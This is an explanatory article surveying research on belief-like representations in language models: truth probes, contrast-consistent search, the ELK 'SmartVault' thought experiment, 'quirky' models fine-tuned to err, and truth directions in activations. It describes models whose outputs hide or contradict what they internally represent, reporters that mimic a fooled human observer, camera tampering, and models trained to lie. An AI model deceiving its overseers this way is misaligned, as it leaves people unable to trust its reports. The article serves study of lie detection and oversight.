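# Belief-like representations in large language models: latent knowledge, truth probes and standards for belief

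## Why look inside a language model for what it believes?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. It can write essays and answer questions by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating. People who use these programs often say that a model "knows" or "thinks" something, and researchers in computer science, AI safety and philosophy have tried to find out whether that is more than a manner of speaking. They look for belief-like representations, meaning internal states that function enough like beliefs for the word to be useful.

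Much of the interest is practical, because a model's output may omit or even contradict something the model has worked out. Latent knowledge is information that a model has and uses internally, whether or not it appears in the output. Anyone who relies on a model has reason to want access to this information.

### How text becomes activations

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model predicts the next word. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "Orleans" gains information from "New", and the list for "in" gains information from all the words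 before it. Then a small neural network transforms each list separately. The numbers computed at each layer are the model's activations. The prediction comes from the last token's list at the last layer, so any information that affects the prediction must end up there. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

The model learns geography during training, without anyone entering the facts by hand. In pre-training, developers give the model the beginning of a passage, compare its prediction with the token that follows, and slightly adjust the model's internal settings so that the right token would have scored higher. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text. In a second stage, fine-tuning, people usually score several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and developers train the model towards the answers that scored well.

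A probe is a small, separate classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether it is true. To build one, a researcher typically runs many statements known to be true or false through the model, saves the activations for each, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The probe does not receive the statement itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. They cite studies that successfully decoded other properties, including grammatical features, such as whether a word is plural, and the state of the board in the game Othello.

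Whether a probe could find a *belief* depends partly on what beliefs are. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, we might say that a woman took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Eliminative materialism is the view that this practice is a mistaken theory and that nothing in the brain corresponds to its terms, just as nothing in a fire corresponds to "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Language models are an unusual test case because researchers can read and change every number in them. If researchers found a state that tracks whether statements are true and helps to determine the output, "belief" would refer to something, at least in that model. If they found only unrelated cues, talk of a model's beliefs would look more like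 a convenient shorthand. Even that result would not refute folk psychology in general. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, decision theorists derive a person's beliefs from her preferences without examining her brain, and people used the concepts of belief and desire successfully long before brain scans existed.

### Why not just ask?

A model's answer to a question about its beliefs is output shaped by both stages of training. Pre-training favours text like what people write, including their errors. Fine-tuning favours what raters like, and Herrmann and Levinstein say it makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. Neither stage directly rewards a model for making its statements match what it has worked out. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. Race or gender could determine its recommendations internally,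 while its written justifications gave respectable reasons that did not reveal this.

With people, economists can make honesty pay. Suppose someone announces a probability *x* for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim turns out true, and 1 − *x*² dollars if it turns out false. If she really gives the claim probability *p*, her expected payment is

*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *x*²],

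which is highest exactly when *x* = *p*. With *p* at 0.7, the honest answer earns 79 cents on average and a pretence of certainty earns 70. Nothing of the kind works on a language model, Herrmann and Levinstein observe, since it cannot receive the money and there is no particular reason to think it would care.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this worry into a precise problem, with a burglar-proof building as its main example. It was published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on making AI systems act as people intend.

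The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and too many moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them for her. The core of the system is a predictor, a trained model that takes the current camera view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches many sequences of actions for one whose video they would approve of.

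Some sequences lead to a video of a diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is safe, and others because someone has swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict correctly that a tampered camera will go on showing a diamond, the predictor has to take the tampering into account somewhere in its computation, so the computation contains information that the video leaves out. Christiano and colleagues think the owner should install more cameras, but they do not want to depend on them. A clever enough plan might get around all of them, and it is a bad sign if she needs ever more sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

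To question the predictor instead, the engineers could attach a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truth probe is in effect a very small reporter. Nobody can supply reliable answers for the complicated cases, so the engineers train the reporter on easy ones. They have a weak AI run the vault, so a person can always tell what happened from the video and the AI's actions, and they train the reporter to match that person's answers. They hope the reporter will still answer truthfully when the plans are more complicated.

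The reporter might not give the predictor's own answer, even without bad luck in training. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it, and that the human judge reasons with a different, smaller one. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". One possible reporter, the direct translator, looks up the diamond's location in the predictor's net and states it in human terms. Another, the human simulator, ignores nearly all of the predictor's net. It works out what a person would conclude from seeing the predicted video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

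| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

Training includes only cases like the first two and tampering so crude that any viewer would spot it. The training loss is a sum of penalties, one per training example, and each penalty depends only on the reporter's answer and the human's. Two reporters that give the same answers on every training example therefore have the same loss, even if they work differently inside and give different answers on other inputs. If the human judge makes a mistake on any training example, the human simulator has a lower loss than a truthful reporter because it copies the mistake.

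Better training data can catch some reporters that imitate a human observer, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues consider letting one person operate the vault, tamper with it in a sneaky way, and supply the true answers. If people could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera and she exploits one, an observer who thinks of only three others will see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will then answer incorrectly, and training will penalise it. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for all hundred flaws will answer correctly. That reporter fails only when the AI exploits something no human understands, such as an obscure fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory, and no human can put that case into the training set. Favouring simple reporters doesn't obviously help either, because the human simulator needs only a model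 of a person, which may well be simpler than a translation of everything in the predictor.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ways to elicit latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* pairs each main family of proposals with a counterexample. One proposal, by Sam Marks, would penalise a reporter for changing its answer sharply when the world has changed only a little.

  

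A thief could raise a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond, and do it faster at each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the video shows nothing odd. The direct translator gives the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". Engineers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes little. But they can only measure how much the predictor's activations have changed. If the predictor represents the world in something like sentences, inserting a "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, and the penalty then falls on the direct translator for reporting honestly.

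All of this relies on an intuitive sense of "know". Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition, and they stick to cases where nobody would dispute the word. They list some signs that a model knows a fact, such as a feature of its computation that reliably correlates with the fact and improves the model's predictions by doing so. But they do not offer these signs as necessary conditions, or as a test that would work on an arbitrary system. An intuitive sense is good enough for a thought experiment, but it is harder to rely on with a real network, where researchers have to decide whether a particular pattern of activations amounts to knowledge.

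Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either solving the problem or understanding clearly why it is hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC now works on formal mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which it calls the most promising approach to the same agenda. In the 2026 post *returning to arc*, its executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

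Training on easy questions and hoping that the method works on hard ones is still not safe. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods and methods that use no human labels against three realistic difficulties. No technique did reliably well on all three.

### Can a next-word predictor believe anything?

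Some critics think the search for beliefs inside a language model is misconceived. Murray Shanahan, in a 2022 paper that Herrmann and Levinstein quote, holds that a bare language model does not really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related objection in 2020, arguing that a system that learns only from the form of text has no way to connect its words to things in the world or to anyone's intention to communicate.

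Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan cannot validly infer how a system achieves its goal from the goal alone. Developers train a model to predict text, but keeping track of what is true might be a good way to do that. They compare this to evolution. Natural selection selects for spreading an organism's genes, not for tracking truth as such, yet it produced human beings, who track the truth in at least some domains some of the time. Since the claim that evolution only maximises reproductive fitness does not show that people lack beliefs, the claim that a model only predicts the next token does not show that it lacks them.

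The reply seems right, but it establishes only a possibility. The two kinds of pressure also differ, since misjudging the edge of a cliff directly harms an animal, whereas pre-training penalizes a model only for mispredicting text, and plenty of text is false. To continue a horoscope, or a forum thread claiming the moon landing was faked, it helps to represent what the writer would say next, true or not. A language model could therefore track truth, or what people tend to say, or each of these in different contexts. This raises the SmartVault problem again, because a probe trained on statements that people have labelled could detect whether people would call a statement true, rather than whether it is true, and score just as well.

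Bender and Koller's worry also remains, because Herrmann and Levinstein set aside questions of reference and communicative intent and concentrate on whether a state tracks truth and guides what the model does. Even on that narrower question, they claim only that belief is a live hypothesis. They write that describing models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful if no representation turns out to fit the role. It is then largely an experimental question whether a model internally marks statements as true or false and uses those marks to determine its output. Contrast-consistent search, an early attempt to answer it, trained its probe without human labels, so the probe had no human answers to copy.

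## What did the first probes for knowledge find?

### How contrast-consistent search works

Most probes learn from human labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a probe without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the answer to a clear yes-or-no question. If a model internally marks statements as true or false, it should mark one answer true and the other false. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of the activations to behave this way, so CCS looks for a probe that gives the two answers opposite outputs.

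The method starts from contrast pairs, each of which is one question written twice with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run both texts through the model and save the activations for the last token. In each pair, one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researchers average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts. Both sets now have an average of zero, so a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, can no longer separate them by their endings. The difference between true and false remains, because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others.

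Call the probe's output, a number between 0 and 1, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. The loss for one question is

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small when at least one output is close to 0. With 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Both terms are needed because a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25, while one that always outputs 0 has a confidence loss of 0 but a consistency loss of 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs and leaves the language model unchanged.

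To answer a question, the trained probe averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. In the example that gives 0.85, which counts as "Yes". But training uses no labels, so it doesn't determine whether a high value means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues calculated each probe's accuracy under both interpretations and kept the higher figure, so the accuracy they report for CCS cannot fall below 50%.

They tested CCS with six models on ten datasets, covering review sentiment, text topics, story endings, common sense and questions about short passages. They compared it with each model's own answers, calibrated by shifting the cut-off so that the model gave each answer half the time. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Over the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time and the calibrated answers were right 67.2% of the time. A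 probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS did not find.

The results also varied widely between models. CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% on T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% on RoBERTa. GPT-J was the only one of the six models that simply predicts the next word from the words before it, as today's chatbots do. CCS scored 61.7% on GPT-J, compared with 56.0% for the model's own answers and 78.1% for the supervised probe.

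A gain of four points is modest, but the aim was to recover what a model knows when its output is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore began each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, hoping that the models would imitate the errors. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model knew better than it answered, though the evidence is somewhat weaker because, according to a footnote in the paper, the model behaved similarly when the opening questions had correct answers. The prefix may have confused it simply by being unusual.

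The best evidence that CCS finds something general is that its probes transfer between datasets. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same one, so it was not just learning which label tends to be right on a particular task. But a much cruder method did nearly as well, scoring 70.1%. It takes the difference between the activations for the two halves of each pair and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which those differences vary most, without a consistency or confidence loss. If CCS succeeded because those losses capture the logic of truth, removing them should have lowered accuracy by more than about one point.

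### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss cannot single out truth. Their proof works for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter z, with *h* equal to 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs *h* for the "Yes" text and 1 − *h* for the "No" text has a consistency loss of [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because one of its two outputs is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, yet in the z example it answers "Yes" to exactly those questions that contain a z.

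A second theorem extends the point to imperfect probes. You can turn any trained probe into one that gives whatever answers you like, at the same loss, by replacing both outputs *p* with 1 − *p* on the questions whose answers you want to change. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first pair sums to 1.1 and the second to 0.9, which are equally far from 1, so the consistency loss is unchanged. The confidence loss is also unchanged once you correct a small asymmetry in the original formula.

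Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems prove only that such probes exist, not that training will find them or even that a linear probe could compute their outputs from a model's activations. Most features as arbitrary as the letter z are probably not easy to read off with a linear probe. Truth might be, and then CCS could find it in practice even though the loss doesn't guarantee it. Which feature training finds depends on which ones are prominent in the activations, and only experiments can settle that.

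So they added a prominent feature. They took prompts asking whether a film review was positive or negative and ended each with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random but the same for both halves of a contrast pair. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), accuracy in classifying the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed". A substantial share of the CCS probes had also learned to do this, with 100% accuracy, although they differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting weights.

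Real data doesn't end in "Banana", so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. This is close to the problem Christiano and colleagues feared with the human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude. In an instruction-tuned version of T5, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her view emphatically.

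Each text contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once in the answer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may therefore just detect whether the two words match, rather than the model's representation of Alice's belief. Either way, the probe doesn't measure the review's sentiment.

Their third case is harder to explain by word matching. The task was to name the topic of a text. In the examples that opened the prompt, Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, which she mislabeled because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, and the rest gave the correct one. PCA stayed accurate.

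Burns had suggested, roughly, that researchers could collect all the truth-like features and pick out the model's own view, assuming there would be only a few. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding further rules of logic to the loss would not rule them out.

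### What happens when you add "not"

Earlier in 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained a supervised probe using 6,084 statements, labelled true or false, on six subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. The probe was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. It did well when they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, a test it could not pass by learning facts about one subject.

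Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that tracks truth should work on these as well as on affirmative statements. The figures below give the range over three late layers. In the second column, the training data contained only affirmative statements about other subjects. In the third, it contained the affirmative versions of the test statements, along with negated statements from the other subject.

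| Subject | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Scores well below 50% are more informative than scores at 50%. A probe that guessed at random would be right half the time, so one that is right 37% of the time is detecting a systematic pattern but interpreting it backwards. This would be expected if the probe responds partly to whether "earth", "orbits" and "sun" belong together and too little to the "not". Later work traced the failure to a second direction in the activations that depends on polarity.

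CCS did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs made of a statement and its negation, and the loss was very low while accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. On one layer the probe's average output was 0.990 for affirmative statements and 0.012 for negated ones. It had learned to detect the word "not", which gave a low loss because the outputs were consistent and confident. The journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models* limits this claim to the nonlinear probes. Subtracting each group's average stopped linear probes from separating statements from their negations, but they found other directions with a low loss and no relation to truth.

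The choice of layers put the probes at a disadvantage. All three were among the last nine of sixty, and Mallen and colleagues, whose work comes next, found that middle layers generalise better. Levinstein and Herrmann also expect that more negated statements in training would produce better probes. But their deeper objection would remain, because supervised probes have to be trained and tested on statements that people can label with certainty. This excludes "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices", and leaves statements that are easy to look up and widely accepted. Among such statements, being true coincides almost perfectly with being both true and commonly believed, with appearing in textbooks, and with being accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these other properties would score just as well, and might score better where the labels contain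 a popular mistake. For example, the data include the statement that humans have five senses, which isn't clearly true.

Training a probe without labels doesn't help distinguish truth from common belief. For a well-known fact, most people accept the statement and reject its negation, so a probe for common belief, like a probe for truth, gives opposite outputs for the two.

Levinstein and Herrmann also warn against reading a probe's output as the model's degree of confidence. Changing a CCS probe's outputs from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers its loss from 0.16 to 0.0001, however uncertain the model is. Supervised probes have a different problem, because they can turn a model's activations into accurate predictions that play no part in what the model does. Similarly, if your uncle were always wrong about the stock market, you could forecast it well by reversing everything he told you,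 but your forecasts would not be his beliefs.

### Models that go wrong for Bob

In the experiments described so far, when a model gave a wrong answer, it was hard to tell whether it also represented the right one internally. To address this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make specific mistakes. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 fine-tuned models. Each was trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt was trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so it should label 35 + 41 = 86 as true.

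The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name and then tested them on prompts with Bob's. For Alice, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn either one from this training data. The two differ only for Bob. This is the same problem as in SmartVault, but in a setting where researchers know the truth.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly gave the correct answer even when the model output Bob's answer. In later layers, some of them predicted the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then measured how much of the gap it closed between a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a supervised linear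 probe on contrast pairs, closed 89% of the gap. When they trained it only on Alice's easiest quarter of the questions and tested it on Bob's hardest quarter, it still closed 75%.

This is the best evidence among the early experiments that a model can represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. But it gives little support to label-free probes. CCS, which needs no labels, closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. Label-free methods are attractive because they can also train on questions nobody can answer, but CCS closed only 15% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the data.

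These models are artificial, and fine-tuning a model to give wrong answers might change what it represents as true as well as its outputs. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, report that models trained to lie often do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier successes and failures of lie detectors hard to interpret. In the quirky models, at least, the right answer could still be recovered, since a probe trained on correct labels in Bob's own prompts closed 98% of the gap.

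How much a detector adds also depends on how well simply asking the model works. In 2025 Anthropic fine-tuned models to lie and then asked them to classify their own statements as truthful or not. Asking alone gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best technique Anthropic tried raised it to 0.88. However, the fine-tuning had not taught the models to defend their lies, and a model that defended its lies would be a harder test.

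### Eliciting answers without labels since 2025

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, pursued the same aim as CCS without a probe. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, has a model label a set of examples and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. The problem is to find a good set of labels when nobody knows the correct ones.

The algorithm scores a set of labels in two ways. The main one is mutual predictability. Show the model every example with its label except one, and see how much probability it gives to the missing label. If the labels mark correct arithmetic as true and incorrect arithmetic as false, the model can pick up the pattern and fill the gap. If they are random, it can't. The other part of the score is a penalty for contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both counting as true. Written out,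 the score is

α · Σ log *P*(label *i* | example *i* and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. The algorithm starts from a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs contradictions as it goes. It keeps a change that raises the score, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it so that it doesn't get stuck.

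Wen and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 models, with CCS as one of the comparisons. They report CCS's results for its best layer and the better of the two directions.

| Task | CCS | Model's own labels | Human-provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

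The last column uses the benchmark's correct labels for the first two tasks and one person's judgement per example for the third. The comparison with CCS isn't quite fair, since CCS fits a small linear probe while the other method fine-tunes all or part of the model. The gap on misconceptions is still striking, because the popular answer there differs from the true one.

Mutual predictability answers only half of Farquhar and colleagues' objection, although Wen and colleagues say that it answers the objection. An arbitrary way of sorting the questions no longer gets a perfect score, because a model couldn't work out a missing label from the others. But a model given a hundred reviews labelled by their last word, "Banana" or "Shed", could easily label the next one, and the same is true of labels that follow Alice's opinion. The score doesn't favour truth over other patterns that the model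 can continue just as easily.

Wen and colleagues' own failure case supports the same conclusion. They made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only to judge which was better. As they expected, the method did no better than chance, because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun. The method finds whatever concept the prompt makes most salient, and for their three main tasks that was the right one. Canavan and colleagues also found label-free methods unreliable in their 2026 tests.

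Internal Coherence Maximization also has a drawback for anyone interested in beliefs. It produces a model that gives better answers, which is good evidence that the information was already in the model, but it doesn't show where the information is or whether the model was using it before the fine-tuning. CCS, when it works, identifies a particular pattern in the activations that researchers can examine and alter.

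## Is there a direction inside language models that stands for truth?

You can treat a model's activations for one token at one layer as the coordinates of a point. If the model represents truth in a simple way, the points for true statements should lie further along some straight line than the points for false ones. Researchers call such a line a truth direction. Every linear probe defines a line, so finding one proves little. The more important tests are whether the same line separates true from false statements on other subjects and in other kinds of sentence, and whether moving a point along it changes the model's output.

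### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied the negation failures using much simpler statements. They filled in fixed templates to make statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". They added negated versions and pairs joined by "and" or "or", and ran them all through the versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

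A next-word predictor has to represent how probable a text is, and probable statements are often true, so a probe could easily detect probability instead of truth. Negated statements help separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for the negated city statements and −0.89 for the negated Spanish ones. Marks and Tegmark also made a control set of ordinary text with no truth value that ended in either the most probable token or the hundredth most probable.

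To decide which activations to use, they compared two prompts, one asking for a verdict on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and the other on "The city of Toronto is in Canada". They copied activations from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt, one position and layer at a time, and checked whether the verdict moved towards "TRUE". It did at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. They guessed that the model stores a judgement about the whole sentence at the end of the statement, so they took their data from there.

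Their mass-mean probe is about as simple as a probe can be. Call the average activations of the true statements μ⁺ and those of the false statements μ⁻. The direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The probe scores a new statement by subtracting the overall average from its activations and taking a weighted sum, with the numbers in θ as the weights. A total above zero counts as true. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, finds the weights that best separate the training examples. If some other feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts the weights away from that feature. This helps with classification, but the weights may no longer point in the direction along which the model represents truth.

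Marks and Tegmark first plotted the activations using PCA, which doesn't use the true/false labels. In the two larger models, true and false statements on each subject formed visibly separate groups, but the direction from false to true wasn't always the same across subjects. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, whereas in the 70B model they separated in the same direction. In the 7B model, these statements clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained "eighty".

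Probes trained on one subject also worked on others. In the 13B and 70B models, every type of probe trained on number comparisons was more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. The 7B model's probes generalised less well. Probes trained on the control text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge, so the other probes can't have been detecting probability alone.

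The third line of evidence came from interventions, or deliberate changes to a model's activations. Marks and Tegmark added θ to the activations at the end of a false Spanish statement, or subtracted it for a true one, and measured how far the model's verdict moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. In the 13B model, a mass-mean direction taken from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. The logistic regression direction scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of whether the model uses the direction the probe found.

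These numbers are impressive, but a mass-mean direction taken from the control text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this. They point out that truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for affirmative Spanish statements, so pushing towards "probable" may have much the same effect as pushing towards "true". They also accept that their statements are too uncontroversial to separate truth from common belief.

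### Why "not" misled the early probes

The polarity of a statement is whether it is affirmative or negated. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced the negation failures to two directions that a probe can easily mix up. Along the general truth direction, *t*_G, true statements lie on the same side whatever their polarity. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, *t*_P, true statements lie on one side if they are affirmative and on the other if they are negated. In their model, the activations for a statement are roughly

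topic average + *τt*_G + *τpt*_P,

where *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

An invented two-dimensional example shows how a probe trained only on affirmative statements can misclassify negated ones. The horizontal axis is the general direction and the vertical axis is the polarity-sensitive one. If true affirmative statements average (1, 2) and false ones average (−1, −2), a mass-mean probe trained on them is the difference, (2, 4). A true negated statement at (1, −2) then scores 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6, so the probe classifies it as false. With all four kinds of statement in the training data, the average true statement is at (1, 0) and the average false one is at (−1, 0). The probe is then (2, 0), and the position on the vertical axis no longer affects the score.

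| Statement | Position | Score when trained on affirmatives | Score when trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The probe trained on affirmatives gets every negation wrong, which would explain why real probes could score well below 50%. In Meta's LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that the general direction separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found the same pair of directions in models from Google and Mistral. They found no substantial third direction when they added German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or".

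Later work suggests that this pair of directions is more like a stage in the computation than a permanent feature. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about a third. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated, and a probe trained only on affirmative city statements also worked on negated ones.

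Model size also matters. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes generalised on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. Bao and colleagues conclude that the early failures lay in the models rather than the probes. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, a low bar, and they took the 8B model's activations from around layer 12, where polarity still has a large influence. A later layer might have made the smaller model look better.

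Bao and colleagues also ruled out the probes as the source of the pattern. When they replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers, the probes' AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

### One direction or several?

Probes trained on short factual statements can also classify answers to questions. Bao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer trivia questions 20 times each, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. A probe classed 80% of the answers as true, and 64.1% of those were correct. The probe is useful as a filter, but more than a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

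Probes transfer less well to harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. A probe trained on sums with one operation transferred well to statements about cities but poorly to sums with two or three operations. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could do the longer sums. If a model doesn't work out whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) is 13, its activations contain no answer for a probe to find. This explanation fits the five-city result less well, because information about the correct answer was present, but not along the direction found by the two-city probe.

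In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. They wrote or adapted statements that are true by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, in fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or in ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the other four. The same probes did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on two kinds of lying.

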